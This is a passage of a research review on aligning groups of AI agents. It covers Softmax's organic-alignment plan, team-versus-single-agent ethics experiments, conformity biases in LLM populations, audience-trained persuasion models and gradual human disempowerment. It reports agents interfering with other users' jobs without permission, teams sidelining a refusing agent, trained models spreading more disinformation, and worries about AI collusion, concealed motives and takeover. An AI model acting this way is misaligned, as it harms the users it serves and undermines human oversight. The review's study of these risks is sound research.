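The two games produced different social preferences. In Cleanup, agents apparently only needed to value other players' rewards. The network that evolved in Harvest had two large parts with opposite effects, and Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed to make sure others weren't taking too many apples. This difference was an argument for evolving such preferences instead of writing them by hand, and it suggests that a concern for others that works well in one setting may fail in another.

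Wang and colleagues say that their method isn't a standard case of multi-level selection, because the policy networks keep moving from one reward network to another. Members of a body can't move between bodies in this way. The researchers compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread whether or not the people who follow it do well individually. Their agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which real agents rarely do. The researchers also set the shared goal themselves, by counting total points as a group's success and making every member of a group use the same reward network, whereas nobody does this for two firms with competing owners.

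### How parts begin to act as a whole

Shared rewards give agents a reason to help each other, but they don't by themselves make a group act as a unit. In *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, Tissot, Levin and colleagues looked for conditions under which simple parts start to behave like a single larger agent. They used computer models with a deliberately minimal definition of an agent as anything that can take one of two actions to reduce its own stress.

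They found that feedback on timing was enough. When parts became more likely to respond at the same moment as others, groups of parts suddenly began to respond to outside stresses as one. These groups could do at a larger scale what the parts had done individually, and the system became measurably better at solving problems. The researchers suggest that synchronised cell division might play a similar role in the development of organisms and in the origin of multicellular life.

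The two agents that stay with the old metering method do so because neither gains by switching alone. If they tend to change at the same time, they could move straight to the better method. But changing at the same time is harmful when the task needs agents to do different things, as with the two pumps, where exactly one should run.

In the title of this work, "inner alignment" means that parts act in step. AI safety researchers use the same phrase for whether a trained model has the goal that its training rewarded. Under the work's minimal definition of an agent, a thermostat would also count as one. The result therefore provides evidence about how parts come to act together, but little about whether they would come to care about each other.

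In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) examines how much freedom the parts of a system need. Bennett describes a system as a stack of layers, each making the next one possible. Cells make up organs, and organs make up organisms. In a computer, hardware runs machine code, which runs the software that contains an AI model. In most AI systems, only the model adapts, while the chip and its instructions stay fixed. In a body, every layer adapts, which Bennett calls *delegation*. Bennett argues that delegation makes living things more intelligent than current AI, if intelligence means adapting with little data and energy.

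According to the central theorem, the Law of the Stack, the adaptability of one layer limits the adaptability of the layer above it. Bennett measures adaptability by the *weakness* of a policy, which is roughly how many options it leaves open. For example, a team with two pumps that can each be on or off can choose a total flow of 0, 1 or 2. If the manufacturer has fixed one pump permanently on, the team can only choose 1 or 2, however well it plans.

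Bennett also uses this framework to describe a failure similar to cancer. A group has a common policy only if some way of acting is open to all its parts. For instance, suppose three of a firm's agents can each work with only certain daily amounts of water:

| Agent | Amounts it can work with | After the firm caps pumping at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Sales | 3, 4 or 5 | 3, 4 or 5 |
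| Irrigation | 4, 5 or 6 | 4, 5 or 6 |

At first, all three can agree on 4. After the cap, no amount is acceptable to all three. The sales and irrigation agents could still agree on 4 or 5 if they got some water elsewhere, perhaps by bypassing the firm's own rule. In Bennett's terms, the collective has lost its identity, and some of its parts continue without the rest.

Bennett calls this cancer-like "purely by analogy". Cancer is usually explained as cells escaping the controls on them, whereas the group in Bennett's model breaks up because the controls are too tight. A firm whose agents have stopped working together might therefore need to tighten its rules if the agents have escaped them, but loosen them if the rules were too tight.

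The theorem sets a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that lower levels will use greater freedom well. Bennett gives examples of good delegation, such as armies that let local units depart from detailed orders and drone swarms without a leader, to build intuition, and says they aren't empirical proof. Earlier experiments found that a learner that preferred the weakest policies did 110% to 500% better than one that preferred the simplest. This result supports weakness as a guide for learning, but the experiments didn't test whether groups of AI agents become safer when people delegate more to them.

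### Softmax's organic alignment

Softmax takes the biological comparison furthest. It holds that all alignment between individuals consists of sharing fundamental goals. Individuals who depend on each other can come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, and Softmax calls this "organic" because living things often align this way. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells have different day-to-day goals but share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing. Softmax also considers the organism a new individual, whose goals are more than a simple sum of the cells' goals. If so, the weighted sums in Harsanyi's theorem could not describe the organism's goals.

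Whether cells share the body's goal in any strong sense is debatable. In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe parts that act locally and follow their own agendas, which a higher-level objective either aligns or constrains. The larger system changes the conditions around its parts so that their responses to local signals help produce what the whole needs. For example, a tadpole's cells can rearrange misplaced facial features into a normal frog's face, and no cell needs to have that face as its goal. If bodies work mainly by such constraints, they are a less clear model for agents that care about their group.

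In Softmax's view, hierarchical alignment, or control from above, works until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter than its controller. Hierarchical alignment would therefore work less well as AI gets stronger and people need it more. Softmax expects organic alignment to improve with intelligence, because smarter agents would be better at aligning themselves.

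This argument is partly circular. A smarter AI is more likely to know when its instructions rest on a factual mistake, but it won't necessarily have better goals than the people instructing it. An agent can use its intelligence to serve the group's goal if it already shares that goal, or to hide that it doesn't share it.

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was once interim chief executive of OpenAI, now runs Softmax. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he argued for AI systems that develop genuine care for their local communities. A reader of the company's plan objected online that they wanted AI that accepts correction and follows a specification precisely, and could not see how training in simulated worlds would produce it. Shear agreed that it would not and said this was intentional, because any specification of what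 is good is a simplified model that will fail in situations far from those its writers had in mind. An AI that simply obeys will also sooner or later receive a bad command and carry it out. Shear thinks the only safe AI is one that sees itself as part of human civilisation and chooses to care about it.

Softmax plans to start with reinforcement learning in simple game worlds, where agents learn to align with each other in small groups. If this succeeds, each group is supposed to form a larger and more capable agent. The behaviour of these larger agents then becomes the training environment for more capable agents, which learn organic alignment at a larger scale. Softmax wants to repeat this cycle, improving its theory each time, until the agents can reach organic alignment with people.

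Learning is hard in such worlds because every agent is trying to learn its role from others that are also learning. Independent learners face the same problem in a repeated dilemma. The plan also relies on each step preparing agents for the next. The last step looks the least certain, since people think more slowly than simulated agents, have bodies and histories, and can't play millions of practice games.

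### The benchmark and what Softmax has published

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* presents a set of games, scored by team, that are meant to measure how well an AI agent aligns with others. Softmax draws teams at random from a population and looks for agents whose teams score higher than the rest. For example, if teams that include a certain agent average 12 points and all other teams average 9, that agent is probably a good teammate.

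In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs live on an asteroid, where they gather resources, manage their energy and run machines to produce objects called hearts, while a hostile swarm, the Clips, takes over their facilities. The Cogs can communicate only by moving and displaying emojis, so they have to work out what their teammates intend and make their own intentions easy to read.

Random teams are a sensible design, because an agent can't succeed just by learning the habits of a fixed partner. But a higher team score may come from an agent that gathers resources quickly and ignores everyone else. Sourbut and colleagues noted that separating skill from teamwork requires observing agents alone as well as together. The game also gives every team its goal in advance, so it measures cooperation more than alignment, since agents with any motives could score well as long as they play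 to win. Softmax planned to add games in which agents develop shared goals and values of their own, and to include human players.

Developers used to install Cogs vs Clips through a software package called CoGames. According to PyPI's *cogames* (2026), an entry in the public index of Python software, Softmax retired the package in favour of a new system called Coworld. The final release, from May 2026, contains no working software. The Cogs vs Clips settings did not move to the new system because they depended on infrastructure that no longer exists. Anyone who wanted to repeat an old result would need an archived copy.

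Softmax now describes its product as a universe of multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. Each game, or "coworld", runs as a league with ranked matches and public replays, and outsiders can build and publish new games. This could produce much more varied social situations than a single laboratory could design. The format has also moved the company's public work some way from the original plan, since ranked leagues reward winning and separate games don't require groups to merge into larger agents.

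Softmax's own catalogue, *Essays and research*, lists essays and a reading list, but no paper reporting an experiment in which agents came to share a goal or small groups became larger agents. Three of its entries date from 2026. In October, Bloomin and Shear published *Origins of Trust*, about two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and *The Field of AI Alignment*, a survey of the main approaches and their weaknesses.

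The third paper, *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), makes the case for training AI in social settings. It starts from an online poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. If most people press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Red is the safe choice for an individual. But if 49% of people press blue, 49% die, so the worst results come from populations that are nearly evenly split and can't predict their own behaviour.

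Agarwal reports that AI models often chose blue when they answered quickly, and more often chose red when they reasoned at length. Agarwal doesn't treat this as conclusive, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Agarwal proposes that models pick up cooperative habits from human text, while training on mathematics and code teaches them to treat everyone else's choice as fixed. Models became more reliable programmers by practicing with code they could run and test than by reading about programming, and Agarwal argues that they will similarly need practice in settings where reputation, bargaining and broken trust have real effects. Agarwal calls this practice "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution" but presents no training results.

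### Cancers, coups and outsiders

Several critics have asked whether agents trained this way would hold cooperative values for their own sake or only while cooperation benefits them. Softmax's *Research that inspires us* describes trade and other basic cooperation as a seed of care that can grow into full alignment. That is possible, but an agent that has learned only that cooperation benefits it can behave the same way until cooperation stops benefiting it. Wang and colleagues' agents went further, because their reward networks made other players' success part of their own goal. A useful test for Softmax would be to train agents in a world where they need each other, remove the need, and see whether they still help.

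The evidence from evolution is also weaker than it looks. One critic pointed out that evolution can't do top-down design, so its absence in nature doesn't show that it works badly. Selection between groups produced well-aligned bodies because there were countless bodies and the badly aligned ones died out. With only one group, the between-group term of the Price equation is zero. Softmax can run thousands of groups in simulation and discard the failures, but there is only one human civilisation for the finished agents to join.

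Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail, and says its failures look like cancer, while those of hierarchical alignment look like coups. Agents that share a goal have to keep aligning themselves, and any of them can go wrong at any step, so the group needs something like an immune system to deal with those that do. On this view, an AI that tries to take control of everything has already turned cancerous.

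The comparison is helpful, and cancer may be the better risk if each failure stays small, but the number of agents matters. If a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. How serious that is depends on how much harm a single agent can do before others stop it. A critic raised this with Shear, arguing that the immune system will give a false sense of security if attack is much easier than defence. An immune system is also a means of control, even if nobody is in charge of it, so the contrast with hierarchical alignment is less sharp than Softmax's description suggests. Organic alignment does not rule out coups either. Another critic observed that human societies align in this way and have still produced rulers like Stalin and Mao.

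The same critic worried that AI systems might align with each other and come to see people as parasites. This is a serious concern on Softmax's own account, in which organic alignment arises where individuals depend on each other. AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. If they stop needing people while people need them more and more, the mutual dependence that was supposed to produce the shared goal will be gone.

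Being a full member of a group doesn't guarantee good treatment. A human body disposes of billions of its cells every day because this is good for the body. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) discusses a proposal that people and AI could eventually form a new evolutionary individual if they become closely enough connected. By Griesemer and Shavit's definition, the members of that individual would give up the capacity to reproduce independently. People who want AI to care about humanity usually hope to keep more independence than a cell has in a body.

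A group can harm outsiders even if everyone inside it is content. The between-group term of the Price equation grows in the same way whether cooperative groups produce more food or steal it from their neighbours. At the shared water supply, two firms' agents could sincerely want both firms to flourish and still drain the villagers' wells. Agarwal concedes much of this, writing that the record of cooperative life includes cancers, slavery and factory farming, and that AI agents might learn to conceal their motives faster in an arms race with each other. Agarwal answers that a world of many agents may be coming anyway, so it is worth learning to make them cooperate. This is a reason to do the research, but it leaves open who should count as part of the group.

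Critics have also suggested that the work might mainly make AI more capable. In its mission statement, Softmax calls the plan a form of capabilities growth led by organic alignment, and it now invites users on its website to improve their coding agents by playing in its leagues. Predicting other agents, negotiating with them and coordinating with little communication are useful for almost any purpose, including collusion.

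## What experiments with groups of language models show

Softmax hopes that agents will come to share a goal through long training together. Many companies now build teams from language models that are already trained by giving each copy a role, some tools and a way to send messages. Researchers mostly test such groups by comparing them with a single agent running on the same model.

The conclusions these tests can support depend partly on whether the agents learn by training, only adapt within a conversation, or have no memory and do neither. They also depend on what is being compared. Members of a team have narrower jobs than a single agent, see less of the information and respond to each other, so if the team does worse, any of these differences could be the cause.

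### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten, a consultancy of AI agents wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on conduct that US federal agencies had acted against, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, AI programmers built software. A language model graded each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, using Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave.

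With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics gap for proposals was 2.92 points. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed all refusals. Refusing had little effect in a group, because the other agents stopped emailing the one that refused and finished the proposal without it. Human raters who scored 74 proposals blind also found the ethics gap.

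The agents were not trained for these tasks. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate the consultants' discussion. The researchers don't claim that every model shows the gap.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using five Claude models, again without any training. In one task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

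Either a single agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

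Another task reversed this pattern. The agents built a program that recommends 50 out of 90 news articles, half of which are misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which works safely in teams on one task will do so on the next. (The target of at most 5% misinformation was impossible to meet, since only 45 of the articles were genuine and at least 5 of the 50 recommendations had to be false. But this was equally true for teams and single agents.)

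Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. A programmer agent may never run the finished program, or may notice that it misses patients but treat this as another agent's job. To measure this, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows the percentage-point increase in sepsis cases caught by each arrangement over the basic team, across the five models.

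| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain that the three behaviours don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead is a programmer agent that is responsible for the safety of the whole program and may change any part of it. The safety document is a specification for the whole system, which the manager writes before dividing up the work. The three behaviours account for most of the lead's effect but almost none of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document works by making each programmer more cautious.

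These percentages are associations, and the model that labelled the transcripts knew how many cases each program had missed, which may have influenced its labels. The evidence on remedies is stronger, because the researchers introduced them deliberately and compared the results. Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably, and on the sepsis task it brought teams back to the single agent's level. The lead alone was less consistent, and the group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

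On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7, so diffusion of responsibility probably doesn't fully explain it. Since the programmers in the basic team never talked to each other, the experiment mainly shows the effect of dividing up the work.

Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice as the aligned one. Most people would probably agree when lives are at stake, but the instructions included the budget too, and treating fewer patients costs less. The comparison therefore measures a shift in how the agents weigh patients' lives against the budget.

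On the ten consultancy tasks, the researchers confirmed the earlier gap with Opus 4.1 and found some gaps with Opus 4.7, but the other models had smaller gaps. The replication is partial, and it is not independent because all four researchers also worked on the earlier study. It covers only Claude models, whereas Shen and colleagues included two OpenAI models.

### One agent per user or one for everybody

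The members of those teams all worked for the same principal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users and share a resource. They compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each user has an agent. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from the Claude, GPT and Qwen families:

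- Researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers want their changes in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine patient for each of them.
- A group shares a food order or a holiday booking, and one person has a special request, such as paying more than an even share.

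The agents adapted to messages and events within each run, but nobody trained them. These are the results for the two Claude models when team members could message each other:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of included changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
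| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did.

Faithful agents sharing a water supply do badly because they take too much. When agents shared a computing budget, many took nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Nobody decided which jobs mattered most, and teams wasted much of the budget on work they didn't finish.

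GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. The group as a whole usually scored higher in runs with this interference, so a high group score doesn't rule out behaviour that the affected users would object to.

For shared orders and bookings, much of the problem was timing. In at least 94% of completed runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the message had reached its context in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failures with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% when the failures were rerun without the rule. These failures look more like a software fault than a conflict between users.

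The coordinator has the advantage of both working for everyone and seeing every request, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of divided loyalties from that of divided information. The clinic scenarios partly separate them, because patients explained everything in one call in some scenarios and over several calls in others. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team's gap was 36 points when the information was spread over several calls and 4 points when it came in one. With Opus 5, the gap was 14 and 12 points, so scattered information explains little of it. A cleaner test would add a team of separate agents that all work for the whole group.

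Teams also sometimes did better with less communication. In the clinic runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when members couldn't message each other and 69.5% when they could. The teams without messaging could still read shared patient notes.

### When groups did better

Several changes let teams outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, the researchers told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. But the coordinator didn't have those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that many agents are better than one.

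Teams that shared a computing budget did better when they had a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. A lead made almost no difference to shared orders, where the problem was late messages. Whether a lead helps depends on what is going wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about recommending a safety lead for every team.

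*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that sharing more information does not always help. With a model called Luna, sharing the evidence with the group raised the number of jobs by about 3.5 in one version of the experiment, lowered it by about 1 in another, and made no difference in a third.

Groups can also be far more capable than single agents. Paliskara and colleagues mention that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but they also cite research in which a single agent often matched a team of copies. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, groups did better than single agents on business goals but behaved less ethically, so a company that looked only at business results would prefer the groups.

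### Biases that appear in groups

Groups can settle on a choice that their members had no preference for at first. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random each name a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few rounds and adapts through this memory alone, without training. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a population.

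The researchers tested four models, and with each one, groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter out of ten. Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose first choices were evenly spread. The researchers traced the cause using a version with only the letters Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

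The bias comes from how an agent reacts to its past. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45%. Once M is slightly more common, playing it succeeds more often, so its lead grows until every agent uses it.

So the agents are unbiased only on their first move. The uneven reaction is a property of each agent, and interaction within the group produces the histories that trigger it. A developer can therefore look for such biases by showing one agent many possible histories.

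Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always named the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may already have known how such games end. They described the game to 14 models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. If the models learned this from published research, their agreement is weak evidence that conventions arise spontaneously.

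In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers answered that the models, when questioned, all assumed a single partner. If every agent stuck to the first letter that worked with one partner, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Knowing the game also wouldn't explain why one letter wins more often than another. The critics have a good case against treating these groups as models of human society, but the bias toward certain letters matters for safety wherever it comes from.

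The same three researchers and a colleague then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible short history, and used those probabilities to run most of their simulations. This made it practical to simulate populations of thousands, and the simulations closely matched tests with the models themselves.

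Interaction strengthened some initial preferences, created others and reversed a few. For example, agents based on Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The results also varied by model. Given "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", though their first choices were nearly identical.

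Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A test with 24 agents could therefore show only a mild bias where a large deployment would produce the same result every time. This comparison isolates the effect of interaction unusually well because only the number of agents changes, not their behaviour. However, it covers only very simple choices and groups made up of copies of one model.

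### Majorities that keep themselves going

A separate research group found that agents without any memory can also get stuck. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that each hold one of two opinions. At each step, one agent sees what all the others think and states its own view. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For nearly all of them, one formula gives the chance that an agent picks the first opinion:

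*P* = ½ × {tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *m* is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose a large population of pumping agents chooses between restraint and overdrawing in this way, with *β* = 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards restraint. If the population is evenly split, an agent picks restraint 60% of the time. If 90% favour overdrawing, *m* is −0.8 and an agent picks restraint only 6% of the time. The majority for overdrawing then grows to about 97% and stays there, even though every agent is biased towards restraint. With *β* = 2, such a majority can persist only if the bias is below about 0.27, so it would collapse with a bias of 0.3.

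Based on the models' measured values, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. But groups based on Gemma always returned to preferring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however large the opposing majority was at the start.

Temporary pressure could have lasting effects. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion, waited until the group had switched sides, and then removed them. The group kept its new opinion. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

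As in the naming game, researchers can predict a group's behavior from single agents if they test how those agents respond to a majority. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. That label is more doubtful, because a group can depart from its model's usual opinion without departing from what its principals want. People disagree, for instance, about one of the paper's main examples, whether to classify people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. The agents also saw only a count of opinions, without evidence or arguments, which probably makes conformity look stronger than it would be in a discussion.

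### Leaders and followers

If agents copy each other selectively, some may become more influential than others. Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, looked for this in groups of 9 to 25 agents that draw on a shared canvas. Each agent controls one small square and can see the whole picture. The agents all run on the same model and have no target picture or appointed leader.

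Auber changed the agents' instructions in four phases. In the first, the agents had no limits. Each drew its own elaborate picture, and no common pattern emerged. In the second, any agent that couldn't describe the whole canvas within a word limit had to copy a neighbour. Shared shapes appeared, and some agents were imitated more than others. In the third, the agents tried to make the canvas surprising but easy to describe, and they jointly produced scenes such as a cat drinking milk. In the fourth, they also had to predict how the canvas would change, and all agents could see a ranking of the best predictors and choose to follow them. Leaders emerged, and they changed whenever a new pattern took over the canvas.

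The final result is weak evidence of spontaneous hierarchy, because the agents could see a public ranking and follow those at the top. Auber acknowledges that this design may have produced or strengthened the effect, and proposes repeating the interaction with hidden scores. The uneven imitation in the second phase is stronger evidence, because no ranking existed yet. But some agents would be copied more than others by chance, and Auber did not control for their position on the canvas. The sessions lasted only about an hour. The agents received no training and adapted only to what they saw on the canvas and, later, to the scores.

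### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also change the models themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. Another also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

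The table shows the second method's gains alongside its harms. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
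| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of these six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate. Both models also used more populist language in election messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media.

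The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look cleaner than it is, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. The method behind the sales figure raised the win rate by 6.3 points but increased misleading claims by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of messages. The abstract's election figures also mix different models and methods.

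El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often, but the harms were less consistent. Averaged over both models and both methods, misleading sales claims rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The link between success and harm therefore depends partly on the audience.

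The sales gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment left out real customers' ability to check claims and complain about false ones.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a related study, found less effect from training than El and Zou did. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in behaviour. Training that rewarded successful deception made some lies more convincing but had no clear effect on how often the model lied. The tasks and methods differ from El and Zou's, and 50 steps is a short run, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that pressure to succeed won't always make a model more deceptive.

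El and Zou's comparison shows that training on an audience's choices changed the models, but it does not show that competition between agents changed them. The competing messages in training came from the same model, and no rival learned in response, whereas the agents in research on opponent shaping do learn in response to each other. A single company with no competitor might see the same harms if it trained its model on customer ratings. To separate the two causes, researchers could train one model against a rival that also learns and another on the same audience's ratings without a rival, then compare how often each misleads customers.

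## Aligning firms, markets and states that run partly on AI

People keep some control over firms, markets and states partly because these institutions depend on people. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. People could then lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power, which the paper calls *gradual disempowerment*.

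### How institutions could stop needing people

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them less visibly, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. An institution that treats these people badly enough will be worse off.

Suppose the staff of the two vegetable firms live in the village whose wells run dry when the firms overdraw. If a firm overdraws, its staff strike, which costs it 1.5 a season. When its neighbour restrains itself, the firm now earns 1.5 by overdrawing and 2 by restraining itself. When its neighbour overdraws, the firm earns −0.5 by overdrawing and 0 by restraining itself. Both firms therefore restrain themselves.

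Then AI takes over two thirds of the work, and a strike lowers a firm's payoff by only 0.5. Overdrawing now earns a firm 2.5 instead of 2 if the other firm holds back, and 0.5 instead of 0 if the other firm overdraws, so both overdraw. The threat of a strike no longer protects the villagers, although nobody's goals have changed and every AI agent still serves its firm faithfully.

Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in three areas:

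- *The economy*: people who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want.
- *Culture*: AI produces more of the art, the arguments and even the companionship. Ideas that made people unproductive or got them killed used to put a group at a disadvantage, but they matter less to a group that runs on machines.
- *The state*: a government that gets its taxes from AI companies and its security from machines has less need of its citizens' consent.

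Each change can speed up the others. The villagers would normally ask the regulator to fine the firms. But if the firms pay most of the region's taxes and their AI writes most of its news, politicians have less reason to impose a fine and voters are less likely to demand one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could become effectively irreversible and leave humanity without power.

States that run partly on AI are usually compared to states that depend on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The paper states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Norway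 was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. So the comparison is better evidence that people could lose political influence than that they would become poor, and it suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving while human influence declines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in several scenarios of this kind, but a society in serious disorder might not be able to keep building chips and power stations. It is also hard to tell whether the process has begun. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on how much people use AI don't distinguish uses that give them more control from uses that take it away.

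### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Wages may disappear, he argues, but some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn money of their own, governments can tax it. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will decide what sells. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies will have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. Davidson guesses that a world where AI is technically aligned and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

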